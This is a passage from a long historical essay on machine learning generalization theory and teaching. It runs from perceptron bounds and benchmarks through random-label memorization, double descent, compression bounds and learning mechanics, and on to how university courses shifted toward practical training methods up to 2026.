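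Nilsson's own teaching had also changed. His *Introduction to Machine Learning* (1998), a draft textbook based on his Stanford courses, took a middle ground between theory and applications. He replaced many proofs with plausibility arguments and references, and warned that he had also omitted much that would matter in practice. In *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006), Bishop likewise stated the convergence theorem without proving it and referred readers to earlier proofs, including Nilsson's and his own. He gave PAC learning only a few paragraphs and noted that its bounds greatly overestimate how much data a learner needs.

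Some courses still taught proofs. In the notes for CS229, Stanford's graduate machine learning course, Andrew Ng proved the perceptron's mistake bound and a uniform convergence bound for finite families of classifiers. He then stated the VC bound and concluded that the number of training examples usually has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. His practical advice relied on bias and variance. For example, he suggested more data or fewer features if the test error was far above the training error. The notes had almost nothing on multilayer networks.

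| Book or course | Convergence of the perceptron rule | Error on new data | How to train multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson, 1965 | Proof | Count of separable labellings | Special cases |
| Duda and Hart, 1973 | Proof | The same count, plus test sets | No |
| *Parallel Distributed Processing* and handbook, 1986–1988 | No equivalent for hidden layers | Experiments | Yes, with software |
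| Kearns and Vazirani, 1994 | No | Bounds with proofs | No |
| Vapnik, 1995 | Statement | Bounds, mostly without proofs | Brief description |
| Bishop, 1995 | Proof | Brief account of VC bounds | Yes |
| Mitchell, 1997 | Statement | Bounds, some with proofs | Yes |
| Bishop, 2006 | Statement | Brief account of PAC bounds | Yes |
| CS229 notes, 2000s | Proof | Bounds, some with proofs | Almost nothing |

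Practical results had already begun to contradict some of what students were taught, including the rule that data should grow with the number of parameters. The digit networks of 1989 and the face networks of Lawrence and colleagues had both done well with far fewer examples than the rule suggests. But the evidence was still scattered, and an instructor in 2005 had no better theory to teach.

### Benchmarks

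Shared datasets let researchers judge a method without proving anything about it. Hardt and Recht trace the practice to Bell Labs, where Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky designed a scanner in 1959 and used it to record 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people. Woody Bledsoe trained a classifier on 40 of the writers, tested it on the other ten and got an error of about 60%. Chao Kong Chow used the same split and got 41.7%. John Munson, Duda and Hart later reduced the error to 31.7% with Kesler's version of the perceptron rule. People who tried to read the characters got 15.7% wrong.

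Highleyman had to mail the data on punch cards, and there may have been fewer than 20 copies. Benchmarks became common only in the late 1980s. Charles Wayne, a manager at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, wanted a reliable way to measure progress in speech recognition, and a 1986 program led to a shared dataset called TIMIT. Researchers had objected to being tested twice a year, but they began testing themselves every hour.

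In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), put a collection of datasets online. Langley recalled in *The changing science of machine learning* (2011) that researchers quickly adopted it because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones. Langley had argued for more experimental testing in a 1988 editorial, *Machine learning as an experimental science*.

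The best-known benchmark of the next decade was MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Yann LeCun, one of its creators, kept a list of results on his website. These are some of the entries from February 1999:

| Method | Extra distorted training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | No | 12.0% |
| Network with one hidden layer of 300 units | No | 4.7% |
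| Network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | No | 4.5% |
| Support vector machine | No | 1.1% |
| LeNet-5, a multilayer network with shared weights | No | 0.95% |
| Support vector machine | Yes | 0.8% |
| LeNet-5 | Yes | 0.8% |

Training a support vector machine reliably finds the best solution, and a theory of margins explains why it might work on new digits. LeNet-5 had no comparable guarantee, but it made 15 fewer mistakes out of 10,000 on the original images. The network with 1,000 hidden units had about 795,000 weights, or 13 per training image, and did slightly better than the one with 300. These differences are small enough to be partly luck, but they gave no reason to prefer the support vector machine.

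A theorem limits how far a classifier's test error is likely to be from its risk, and the limit depends on the size of the test set, not on the type of classifier. For one classifier chosen in advance and 10,000 test examples, the test error is within 1.4 percentage points of the risk with 95% probability. For 1,000 classifiers chosen in advance, adding the chances as before shows that, with 95% probability, every test error is within 2.3 points of that classifier's risk.

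The guarantee is much weaker if researchers use earlier scores to design the next classifier. Hardt and Recht describe an extreme case in which someone makes many classifiers that guess at random, keeps those that score above 50% on the test set and combines them by majority vote. With 1,000 such classifiers and 10,000 two-class test examples, the combined classifier will get about 57% of the test set right but do no better than chance on new examples. Duda and Hart warned against this kind of "training on the testing data" in 1973, but researchers later used popular test sets tens of thousands of times.

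At a 1995 conference, Lorenza Saitta also objected that the UCI collection let researchers publish dull papers about tiny improvements. Langley, who had promoted experiments, regretted in 1997 that they had drawn people away from planning, language and other central problems of AI.

Hardt and Recht summarize the resulting approach as "Anything goes as far as training is concerned", provided that the test results are good. They add that if theorists could offer a usable guarantee in advance, a test set would hardly be necessary. Benchmarks also made it practical to teach training without theory, because a student could download a dataset, try a textbook method and compare the result with published ones.

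### What specialists forgot

Even specialists lost track of some early theory. In the acknowledgements to their textbook, Hardt and Recht thank Alexander Rakhlin for pointing them to the early generalization bound for the perceptron, which they say shaped their understanding of machine learning. Another colleague, Kevin Jamieson, was the first to tell them that their Berkeley course was structured much like Duda and Hart's 1973 textbook.

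Hardt and Recht do theoretical research on machine learning, yet someone had to show them the bound, which suggests that it was not widely taught. Their statement that many courses drop proofs altogether is weaker evidence, because they did not count courses and the CS229 notes are a prominent exception.

The leave-one-out argument had remained part of the theory of support vector machines. Vapnik's 1995 book gives a version that uses the number of support vectors in place of the limit on corrections. For the six points on graph paper, this version guarantees that at most three of the six experiments end in an error, compared with at most five for the perceptron.

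## Deep networks and the failure of the classical bounds, 2012–2026

By 2011, machine learning courses usually taught students to keep a model small relative to the data and to distrust a perfect fit to the training examples. The popular textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* warned that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". Researchers built the most successful networks of the next decade without following either piece of advice.

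In 2012 a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It had about 60 million weights and trained on about 1.2 million photographs, or roughly 50 weights per photograph. Under Baum and Haussler's rule of thumb of ten examples per weight, it would have needed about 600 million photographs.

Practitioners soon stopped worrying about perfect fits too. In a 2017 tutorial, Ruslan Salakhutdinov recommended building a very big system and said, "basically you want to make sure you hit the zero training error". Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, quotes this advice and notes that the largest networks grew from under a billion weights in 2016 to over a trillion in 2021. It is puzzling that a perfect fit does so little harm, but Belkin adds that one is not necessary and that practitioners often stop training before they reach it.

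### Networks that memorize random labels

Breiman had asked in 1995 why networks with so many weights don't overfit. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that the usual answers could not be right. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. They replaced every training label with a random one, then trained standard networks without changing the step sizes or any other setting.

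The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. Their training accuracy was above 99% in every case below, with true or random labels:

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels, with regularization | Test accuracy, true labels, without regularization | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.1% | 85.8% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 81.2% | 76.1% | 9.9% |
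| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 53.4% | 52.4% | 10.5% |

Zhang and colleagues had expected training on random labels to fail or slow down substantially. It took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as training on true labels, according to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, an April 2026 post by LawrenceC on the forum LessWrong. The networks also fitted photographs with scrambled pixels and images of pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks were evidently learning whatever pattern remained and memorizing the rest.

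The same thing happened on ImageNet, where a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of 1.28 million random labels from 1,000 categories, although nobody had adjusted its settings for the task. Its accuracy on test images was 0.11%, about the same as guessing.

Regularization means any technique that discourages overfitting. In the table, it consists of weight decay and, for the first two networks, random cropping of the images. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues also used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Turning off all regularization reduced ImageNet test accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%. With weight decay and dropout on, the network still fitted 91.2% of the random labels. However, the small AlexNet failed to fit random labels when weight decay was on.

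Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularization is neither necessary nor sufficient for good results on new data. Without it, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points to 59.8%, but that is still about 600 times better than chance, so something else must account for most of the networks' success. On CIFAR-10, the design of the network mattered more than regularization. The small Inception network, trained without regularization, scored 33 points higher than an unregularized fully connected network with slightly more weights.

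"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" proved that a fairly small network can represent any labelling of its training examples. For n examples with d inputs each, one hidden layer and 2n + d weights are enough. Each hidden unit outputs its weighted sum minus a threshold if the result is positive, and zero otherwise. The construction orders the examples along a direction in which no two coincide. The first hidden unit responds to every example, the second to all but the first, the third to all but the first two, and so on. We can then set the output weights one at a time, because each new unit corrects the next example without changing the outputs for earlier ones.

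### Which bounds the experiment rules out

A VC bound is the same for every source of examples, including the CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels. The small Inception network had a training error of zero and a risk of 90% on those, so any valid VC bound for this network and 50,000 examples must allow a gap of about 90 points between training error and risk. The same bound applies to the true labels, where the actual gap was 14 points.

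Rademacher complexity, a later alternative to the VC dimension, measures how closely the best classifier in the family can match random labels on the given instances. For two classes, it is 0 if the family can do no better than chance and 1 if it can always match the labels exactly. For these networks it must be close to 1, so it gives no useful limit.

Other bounds rely on uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the result in the worst case. This worst case does not depend on the labels, so it cannot explain why the same procedure generalizes with true labels but not with random ones. Hardt and Recht, who co-wrote the paper, had published a bound of this kind for stochastic gradient descent.

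The training procedure itself found the weights that fitted the random labels, so the family of functions it can reach is very large. This counters a possible defense of the classical theory, that training reaches only a small part of what a network can represent and that this smaller family has a low VC dimension.

The argument does not apply to bounds that depend on the labels, because they can be low for true labels and high for random ones. The leave-one-out bound for the perceptron already had this property in 1974, because it depends on the margin, which random labels make very small.

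After 2016, several groups derived label-dependent bounds for deep networks from the margin and the size of the weights, as Bartlett had done for smaller networks in 1996. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested some of these bounds on five-layer networks that classified handwritten digits. They trained each network until it classified 99% of the training digits correctly by a fixed margin. With 100 times as many training digits, the test error fell by a factor of about seven, but the bounds rose by a factor of more than 20. The weights moved further from their starting values with more examples to fit, and this movement counted as added complexity in the bounds. The problem was less severe when each training step used more examples.

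Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that in some cases no bound based on uniform convergence can work. We can see why from a simplified version of their linear example. There are 100 training examples. In each one, a single input carries the signal and equals about 0.07 or −0.07, depending on the label. Another million inputs contain random noise, which forms a vector of length about 1. The weights are the sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label, as they would be after one step of gradient descent from zero.

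An answer is right if the weighted sum times the label is positive. There are three cases to compare:

- For a new example, the signal contributes 0.5. Its noise is unrelated to the noise in the training examples and typically contributes only about 0.01 in either direction, so the answer is right.
- For a training example, the weights contain a copy of its noise, which adds 1. The total is about 1.5, so the answer is right.
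- For a training example with its noise reversed, the copy subtracts 1. The total is about −0.5, so the answer is wrong.

The source is just as likely to produce the 100 reversed examples as the original ones, so the classifier gets every example wrong in a typical sample even though its risk is almost zero. Uniform convergence requires that, for most samples, every classifier in the family has about the same error on the sample as on new data. This condition fails here, even if the family contains only classifiers that training could have produced.

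The leave-one-out argument does not use uniform convergence, but it does little better in this example. It shows only that the average error is at most about 67%, when the true figure is close to zero.

Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that deep networks also learn boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny complications near the training examples. They found this pattern in a network trained to separate two spheres of slightly different sizes. Their proofs cover only specially constructed cases and do not rule out useful bounds for networks trained with weight decay.

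### Double descent

The classical advice assumes that test error falls and then rises as a model grows. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that it can fall a second time. Their main model resembled the Mark I, in that its first layer was random and fixed and training changed only the last layer. They trained it on 10,000 handwritten digits and varied the number of random features that the first layer computed:

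| Number of features | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10,000 | Falls toward zero | Falls, then rises |
| 10,000 | Reaches zero | Peaks, no better than guessing |
| Above 10,000 | Stays at zero | Falls again, below its earlier minimum |

They called this curve "double descent". The interpolation threshold is the point where the model is just large enough to fit the training examples exactly. Adding features beyond this point kept improving the results, and the best model was a kernel method equivalent to having infinitely many features.

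At the threshold, essentially only one exact fit exists, and its weights have to be very large. With more features, there are many exact fits, and the procedure chose the one with the smallest weights. In another experiment, Belkin and colleagues fitted curves to ten points. With 40 random features, the length of the weight vector, adjusted for the number of features, was about 695. With 4,000 features, it was about 159, and the curve was visibly smoother.

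Belkin and colleagues found a similar curve for ordinary networks with one trained hidden layer. For 4,000 digits in ten classes, the threshold was at about 40,000 weights, or 50 hidden units. By the same calculation, a network would need about a billion weights to reach the threshold on ImageNet. They therefore thought that the classical curve still applied to many ImageNet networks of the time.

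Parts of this curve were already known. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites a 1989 paper on learning by linear methods and a 1990 paper on how well the "optimal perceptron" generalizes. Belkin and colleagues suggest that most researchers missed the effect because statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of inputs or used regularization, which can hide the peak.

### Why an exact fit can be harmless

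In linear regression, the model outputs the weighted sum itself, and training adjusts the weights to bring that sum closer to a target number. If there are more weights than examples, many weight vectors usually fit the examples exactly. Zhang and colleagues explained which one stochastic gradient descent finds when the weights start at zero. Each step adds a multiple of some example to the weights, so they are always a combination of the examples, as in the perceptron. Only one exact fit has this form, and it is the shortest weight vector that fits.

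With a single training example (2, 1) and a target of 5, for instance, any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit exactly. Gradient descent starting from zero moves in the direction (2, 1) and stops at the weights (2, 1). Every other solution adds a nonzero multiple of (1, −2), which is perpendicular to (2, 1), so its weight vector is longer.

Choosing the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly can make memorization harmless. Suppose each example has a signal input, +1 or −1, that equals its correct label. It also has a private input that is 1 for that example and 0 for all others, like the extra inputs in Freund and Schapire's proof. Ten of the 100 training examples have the wrong label, and an exact fit must reproduce those labels too.

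If the signal input has weight a, the private weights must have size 1 − a for the 90 correctly labelled examples and 1 + a for the other ten. The squared length of the weight vector is therefore

a² + 90(1 − a)² + 10(1 + a)²

This is smallest when a is 80/101, or about 0.79. A new example has its own private input, whose weight is still zero, so the output is 0.79 or −0.79. Its sign is always correct, even though the model has memorized ten wrong labels.

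Setting a to −1 also gives an exact fit, but the resulting model gets every new example wrong. Its weight vector has a squared length of 361, compared with about 37 for the smallest solution. Both have zero training error, so only the preference for small weights leads to the good model.

Real data have no private inputs, but many weak, unrelated inputs can serve the same purpose, as the noise did in Nagarajan and Kolter's example. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe similar results for linear regression with many inputs, where the exact fit splits into a simple part that makes the predictions and a "spiky" part that memorizes the noise.

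Wrong labels also create a problem for bounds on the gap between training error and risk. If 10% of new labels are wrong too, even the best classifier has a risk of 10%. A classifier that fits its training labels exactly has zero training error, so the gap is at least ten percentage points, however many examples it trains on. A bound could still be true and informative, but would have to be very precise to distinguish a good exact fit from a bad one. After experiments with kernel methods that fitted noisy labels exactly, Belkin called explanations based on such bounds "implausible, if not outright impossible".

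The length of the weights is still a poor general guide to accuracy. Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST digits exactly with a kernel method and got a test error of 1.2%. When they applied a standard filter to the images before fitting, the error halved to 0.6%, although the length of the weights rose from about 220 to 390. Length can help us choose between exact fits to the same inputs, but not between raw and filtered inputs.

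### The margin returns

In classification, the counterpart of the smallest exact fit is the boundary with the largest margin, which the support vector machine finds by keeping the weights small. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent can find the same boundary without a penalty on large weights when it trains a linear classifier on separable data with the logistic loss. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) summarizes the result in *Position*.

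For an example z, already multiplied by its label, the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−w · z)). This loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing even after every example is classified correctly. The examples closest to the boundary have the most influence on the direction of the weights. If w · z is 5 for one example and 10 for another, the first has about 150 times as much influence. These differences increase as the weights grow, until almost all of the influence comes from the closest examples.

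For the six points on graph paper, the perceptron rule stopped at the line where the coordinates add up to 4. Gradient descent on the logistic loss would slowly approach the best line, where they add up to 3.5.

The first step of the perceptron proof applies here too. Each gradient descent update adds positive multiples of the examples, and each example has a component of at least γ in the best direction. In the 1960s this argument showed only that training would end. The newer result identifies the boundary that training approaches if it continues.

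In 2020 Lyu and Li extended the result to certain deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the margin, adjusted for the size of the weights, kept growing after the training error reached zero. But the optimization problem is not convex for such networks, so a growing margin need not approach the largest possible one. Belkin and colleagues point out that margin theory also does not apply to regression and does not predict the second descent.

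### Bounds from compression

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that theorists already had the right tools and that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He recommends a very flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions, which he calls a soft inductive bias.

Wilson illustrated this with polynomials. A 15th-order polynomial can overfit badly on few data points, so he added a penalty that was small for low powers of x and larger for higher ones. The model then used high powers only when they were needed to fit the data. The penalized polynomial did at least as well as both a second-order polynomial and an unpenalized 15th-order one on datasets of varying size and complexity. A 150th-order polynomial with the same kind of penalty could fit pure noise exactly and still describe structured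 data well.

Wilson's main theorem extends the PAC bound for finite families. That bound gives every classifier an equal share of the allowed probability of failure, δ. The extended version gives each classifier h its own share P(h), which must be fixed before anyone sees the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier then satisfies

R(h) ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

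where R(h) is the risk and n is the number of examples. A classifier with a large share gets a tighter bound. One way to set the shares is by file size. If we can store the classifier in C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

Suppose a network trained on 50,000 photographs can be compressed to 10,000 bits. With 95% certainty, its risk is then at most 26 percentage points above its training error. For the small Inception network, with 1.65 million weights at 32 bits each, the same calculation gives a limit of about 1,900 points, which is meaningless because risk cannot exceed 100%.

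This bound also explains the random-label experiment. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 50,000 photographs with ten classes, so a file storing a network that reproduces a random labelling must almost always be about 166,000 bits or longer. The limit is then at least 107 percentage points, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

According to Wilson, researchers have computed non-vacuous bounds of this kind for language models with billions of weights. They had to adapt the theorem because the words in a text are not independent and the usual loss has no upper limit. A non-vacuous bound only has to improve on the trivial limit, so it can still be far above the true error. For a classifier, a test set of 10,000 examples gives a far more precise estimate. The bound is useful because it shows that a trained network's small compressed size is enough to ensure good results.

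Wilson's theory therefore gives a maximum error for a finished network, based on its training error and file size, but does not predict how far a network will compress.

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this leaves the main question open. In classical theory, a limited family of classifiers provably leads to a small gap between training error and risk, with no assumption about which classifiers are accurate. According to newer explanations, training tends to produce simple functions, but whether a function counts as simple depends on how we describe it. Each curve of the form sin(αx) takes only one number to describe, yet the family of these curves has an infinite VC dimension. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that the compression bounds are valid, but object that the bounds are tight only if the data happen to suit the chosen code, and that the theorem does not explain why real data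 do.

This seems right, but it does not contradict Wilson's theorem. Random labels show that networks don't always compress, so the explanation must involve the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest several possibilities, including that the world is simple and that people collect and organize data in ways that create simple patterns. They consider the first possibility too sweeping to explain much.

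### Learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon and 13 colleagues proposed that theorists develop a theory of deep learning modelled on physics, which they called "learning mechanics". It would predict average behaviour instead of giving worst-case guarantees, and would describe overall quantities such as the test error instead of every weight. Physicists likewise predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

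The best argument from Simon and colleagues is that a network is unusually easy to study. Researchers know the exact rule by which its weights change, and can record every weight and every error during training. Networks are complex, but physicists have often dealt with complexity by studying simple cases and limits. Simon and colleagues also point to regularities that already hold across many networks, such as scaling laws, which describe how the error falls as models and datasets grow.

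One useful limit is a network with infinitely many hidden units. Suppose the output is the sum of N hidden units' contributions, divided by √N. The output can then change by 1 when each unit changes by only about 1/√N, or 0.01 with 10,000 units, because the small changes add up. In the limit, the hidden units barely change, and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Diaz-Rodriguez notes that this theory predicts the early training of wide networks well but becomes less accurate as their features start to change.

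If we divide the sum by N instead, each unit has to change by about 1, so the network learns new features even in the limit. Greg Yang built a theory that covers both cases and used it to derive μP, a way of scaling networks. The theory predicts that, with μP, a good step size for a small network will also work on a much wider one. Engineers can check this prediction and use it to avoid repeating expensive trials on the large network.

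LawrenceC reviewed the proposal on LessWrong in *Quick Paper Review*. He argued that learning mechanics had mostly explained facts that researchers already knew, and that its one notable practical success was μP, which he wrote could itself be derived from experiments or a simple toy model. He objected more broadly that learning mechanics is "far less ambitious" than trying to work out what a particular network has learned, because it offers no hope of understanding the algorithms inside one. In a comment on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, he said that academics had responded to the failure of classical theory by lowering their ambition so much that the result was uninteresting.

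A few days later, he partly withdrew the criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had thought μP was one brilliant person's achievement, but learned that it grew out of years of work by several groups on very wide networks. He now credited this work with predictions "confirmed in practice". He still thought it did nothing to solve the puzzles raised by Zhang and colleagues and by Nagarajan and Kolter.

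The charge of lowered ambition is fair if the aim is to explain why a trained network works on new data, or to inspect what it has learned. It is less fair when the theory is compared with the classical bounds, which were more ambitious but gave engineers little they could use on deep networks. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory will not describe everything. So far it can predict how some training settings should change with a network's size, but it has no counterpart to the perceptron's guarantee that training will succeed.

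## How courses turned to training methods, and why, 2012–2026

Machine learning courses already taught little theory when deep learning arrived. A model syllabus on a University of Edinburgh website, based on a survey of courses worldwide, gives an idea of what was typical. It probably dates from about 2008, like its companion, *Courses on machine learning*, a list from the International Association for Pattern Recognition that covers more than 60 universities. For a 40-hour undergraduate course, the model syllabus allows half an hour each for PAC learning and the VC dimension. The 10-hour and 20-hour undergraduate versions leave out both.

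Neural networks took up two of the 40 hours, the same as support vector machines. Clustering, decision trees, graphical models and other methods filled much of the rest. Some later courses spent nearly all their time on neural networks. Theory had taken up only one hour, so most of the extra time for neural networks must have come from these other methods.

### Online courses

In autumn 2011, Andrew Ng taught a simplified version of his Stanford course online, and about 100,000 people signed up. By 2022, more than four million had enrolled, according to *AI training resources for GLAM*, a guide for galleries, libraries, archives and museums. The online course left out the proofs that were in Ng's Stanford notes. He spent two weeks on neural networks and one on practical advice, such as how to tell from the training and test errors whether more data would help. *CS129*, an applied course for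 Stanford students, uses the same videos and requires only basic programming, probability and linear algebra.

Two other online courses of 2012 still taught the theory. Yaser Abu-Mostafa of Caltech devoted five of 18 lectures to generalization and one to neural networks. His sixth lecture explains how a model with infinitely many possible settings can learn from a finite sample, which the course page calls "the most important theoretical result in machine learning". Geoffrey Hinton's course was about neural networks, but it included a short proof, similar to Kakade's, that the perceptron rule converges.

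fast.ai, founded by Jeremy Howard and Rachel Thomas, went furthest in teaching practice before theory. In the first lesson of *Practical Deep Learning for Coders*, which first appeared in 2016, students train an image classifier with a few lines of code. They learn what those lines do later in the course. Howard and Thomas borrowed the idea from the education researcher David Perkins, who pointed out that children play whole games of baseball before they study its finer points. The course requires a year of programming experience and high-school mathematics.

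### CS231n and the standard textbook

Stanford first taught CS231n, its course on deep learning for computer vision, in winter 2015. Stanford (2016) said the course emphasized convolutional networks, which share weights as the 1989 digit network did, because of their recent "dramatic improvements" in recognizing images. In the 2016 course, students went from nearest neighbours and linear classifiers to stochastic gradient descent and backpropagation by the fourth lecture, according to Narayanan's archive (2017). Later lectures included "ConvNets in practice" and "Deep Learning libraries" (Li, Karpathy and Johnson, 2016). About four of the 15 recorded lectures dealt mainly with how to get a network to train, and none with generalization bounds.

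The CS231n notes also contradicted the classical advice about network size. They told students to use the largest network their computers could handle and to control overfitting with regularization. They gave this advice before the random-label experiments of 2016 showed how badly the classical bounds failed, so the course was teaching methods that no theory explained.

*Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, became the standard textbook. It defines the VC dimension and explains what generalization bounds guarantee, but says that practitioners rarely use them for deep networks, partly because they are so loose. It has a chapter each on regularization, optimization and practical methodology. The book also presents the classical U-shaped curve of test error, which the double descent experiments soon complicated.

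Dive into Deep Learning, a later online textbook, acknowledges the missing theory more openly. Its section *Generalization in Deep Learning* reports that deep networks "generalize remarkably well" on many kinds of problems, but warns readers not to expect a straightforward explanation.

### What the syllabuses show

The description of Stanford's general machine learning course, CS229, that accompanied Ng's filmed lectures of 2008 listed bias/variance tradeoffs, VC theory and large margins under learning theory. In Stanford's *CS229* (2025), the description for the fall term, "practical advice" had replaced VC theory and large margins. That description still listed support vector machines and kernel methods, but Stanford's *CS229* (2026), for the winter term, mentions neither.

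A course description is only a rough guide to the lectures. Ng spent about two of the 20 filmed lectures on learning theory. In the summer schedule from Stanford (2024), none of lectures 11 to 16 is about learning theory, and "ML Advice" shares a lecture with fairness and exam review. According to a machine-generated summary from Summify, a CS229 lecture in spring 2026 covered double descent alongside the bias–variance tradeoff. If the summary is right, the content has changed more than the description indicates.

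Other courses openly put practice first. According to its catalogue entry, UC Berkeley's *Introduction to Deep Learning* (2026) teaches the intuitions and "rules of thumb" behind successful methods. A spring course at CMU (2026) has lectures on preparing data, choosing a model and tuning its settings, and two on distribution shift, which occurs when new data come from a different source. Austin Community College's *COSC-3380 Machine Learning I* (2023) prioritizes techniques over the statistics behind them.

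The syllabus for an introductory course at Kalamazoo College offers "concrete examples, minimal theory, and production-ready Python frameworks". The wording closely follows the publisher's blurb for Aurélien Géron's *Hands-On Machine Learning with Scikit-Learn and TensorFlow* (2017), a popular practical textbook.

Some instructors still begin with theory. Dutta's *Schedule* for a University of British Columbia course that began in January 2026 puts generalization bounds and the VC dimension in the second week, the perceptron in the third, and the start of neural networks in the fourth. Tang (2026) opens a lecture on generalization in *Machine Learning*, a course at Edinburgh, by asking how anyone can know that a learned program is correct. Programmers can sometimes prove that an ordinary program is correct on every input, but a trained classifier may make mistakes even on its training examples.

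Neural networks do not dominate every introductory course. Tkachuk reached them in lecture 21 of 23 in autumn 2025. Students in *CS 4361* (2026) at the University of Texas at El Paso learn about the perceptron and support vector machines first. At Swarthmore College, *Deep Learning* was one of several optional books in spring 2026.

The counts below are for courses with enough detail to compare:

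| Course | Learning theory | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Model undergraduate syllabus, about 2008 | 1 of 40 hours | 2 of 40 hours |
| CS229, filmed lectures, 2008 | About 2 of 20 lectures | Part of one lecture |
| Caltech online course, 2012 | 5 of 18 lectures | 1 of 18 lectures |
| CS231n, 2016 | None of 15 lectures | 12 of 15 lectures |
| Dutta's course, 2026 | Much of the first two weeks | From week 4 |

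The perceptron's mistake bound is also still used in teaching. A reading list from HLRS (2025), a computing centre in Stuttgart, includes Benjamin Recht's 2025 lecture blog on *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, his textbook with Hardt. The book proves both the mistake bound and the leave-one-out bound.

Some universities moved theory into advanced courses. The University of Washington (2023) described its advanced course as filling a gap left by the introductory one, which surveys existing methods and how to apply them. One of the advanced course's two planned homework assignments was on theory. Even specialists may study the classical results only briefly. Windows on Theory's *a blitz through classical statistical learning theory* (2021) presents the notes for a single lecture, and the lecturer warns that the treatment will be very rough and rely on "proofs by picture".

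Nobody seems to have published a count of theory and training lectures across many machine learning courses, so it is hard to say how typical these courses are. Morik and Ellebrecht (1995) surveyed machine learning teaching in Europe but called their overview incomplete. Darwish (2022), in *Instructional Designs of Machine Learning*, a Delft bachelor's thesis, found no earlier study comparing how universities teach the subject, and compared a handful of bachelor's courses, mainly on teaching style, prerequisites and broad topics. Crockett (2025), in *Developing an introductory machine learning course*, left a comparison across universities for future work and warned that it would require contacting instructors, because courses change too quickly for departmental websites to be reliable.

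More data is available on neighbouring subjects. *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis* (2026) found that courses in AI-assisted software engineering gave most weight to practical work and that few had supervised exams. The subject is new and built around a tool, so we would expect its courses to be practical.

### What teachers say

Belkin found the bias–variance tradeoff hard to teach once practice had contradicted it. He writes that an instructor should admit ignorance rather than mislead students. He acknowledges that the material in a machine learning class is now remote from the AI most students use. But he thinks current tools would make a poor core for a course because they "change daily", and he doubts that prompt engineering has any fundamental basis.

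Belkin would build the course around linear algebra, optimization and modern learning theory, and add some material on current systems, including transformers, the type of network behind language models. The modern theory, which covers subjects such as double descent and overparameterized models, would replace some of the classical advice. He wants students to ask precise questions and notice when a system fails.

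Kyunghyun Cho of New York University drew a different conclusion from the same developments. In spring 2026, he taught machine learning to undergraduates for the first time since 2020. The first two and a half weeks covered vectors, probability and convex optimization. After that, each Monday lecture covered one concept, and on Wednesday Cho showed how he had used an AI coding assistant to build a complete application around it. Students then built their own applications from scratch.

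There were seven such projects. For the week on clustering, Cho grouped countries by their population and economic data. Generalization and evaluation, taught in a guest lecture, was the only concept without a project. Separate lab sessions explained how the algorithms worked, and one covered what happens when training and test data come from different sources. Cho had decided in advance not to go deeply into how each concept becomes an algorithm, and hoped students would get a feel for it by building software.

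The students finished with 39 projects of their own choosing, eight of them about restaurants or dining. Each team gave a five-minute presentation, and then Cho tried the application in front of the class. Whether it worked mattered most. Cho was delighted with the results, but a few minutes of use is a weak test of a classifier or recommender. It shows that the software runs and gives plausible answers, but not how often those answers are wrong for new users.

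AI assistants also make traditional assignments less useful. Belkin assumes that they can now solve nearly any undergraduate assignment within minutes. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) opened their spring course, *CS231n*, with a slide that put "Vibe Coding??" next to "CS231n Assignments??". Vibe coding means describing a program to an AI and letting it write the code. A student can just as easily ask an AI to prove the convergence theorem.

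### Recht's case against the textbooks

Recht (2025), in *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, makes the strongest complaint about outdated theory. He agrees that the formula behind the bias–variance tradeoff is correct. For squared error, a model's average error is its squared bias plus its variance plus any noise that no model could predict. But the formula does not require either bias or variance to rise when the other falls.

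Suppose ten networks train on the same examples from different random starting weights, and we average their outputs. The combined model has ten times as many weights as a single network. It has the same bias as a single network, because its average prediction over all possible training sets and starting weights is the same. Its variance is lower, because averaging cancels some of the differences caused by the starting weights.

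In another post, Recht lists six lessons from his first machine learning class, some 20 years earlier, which he says are still common in popular textbooks:

- A model that fits its training data perfectly won't work on new data.
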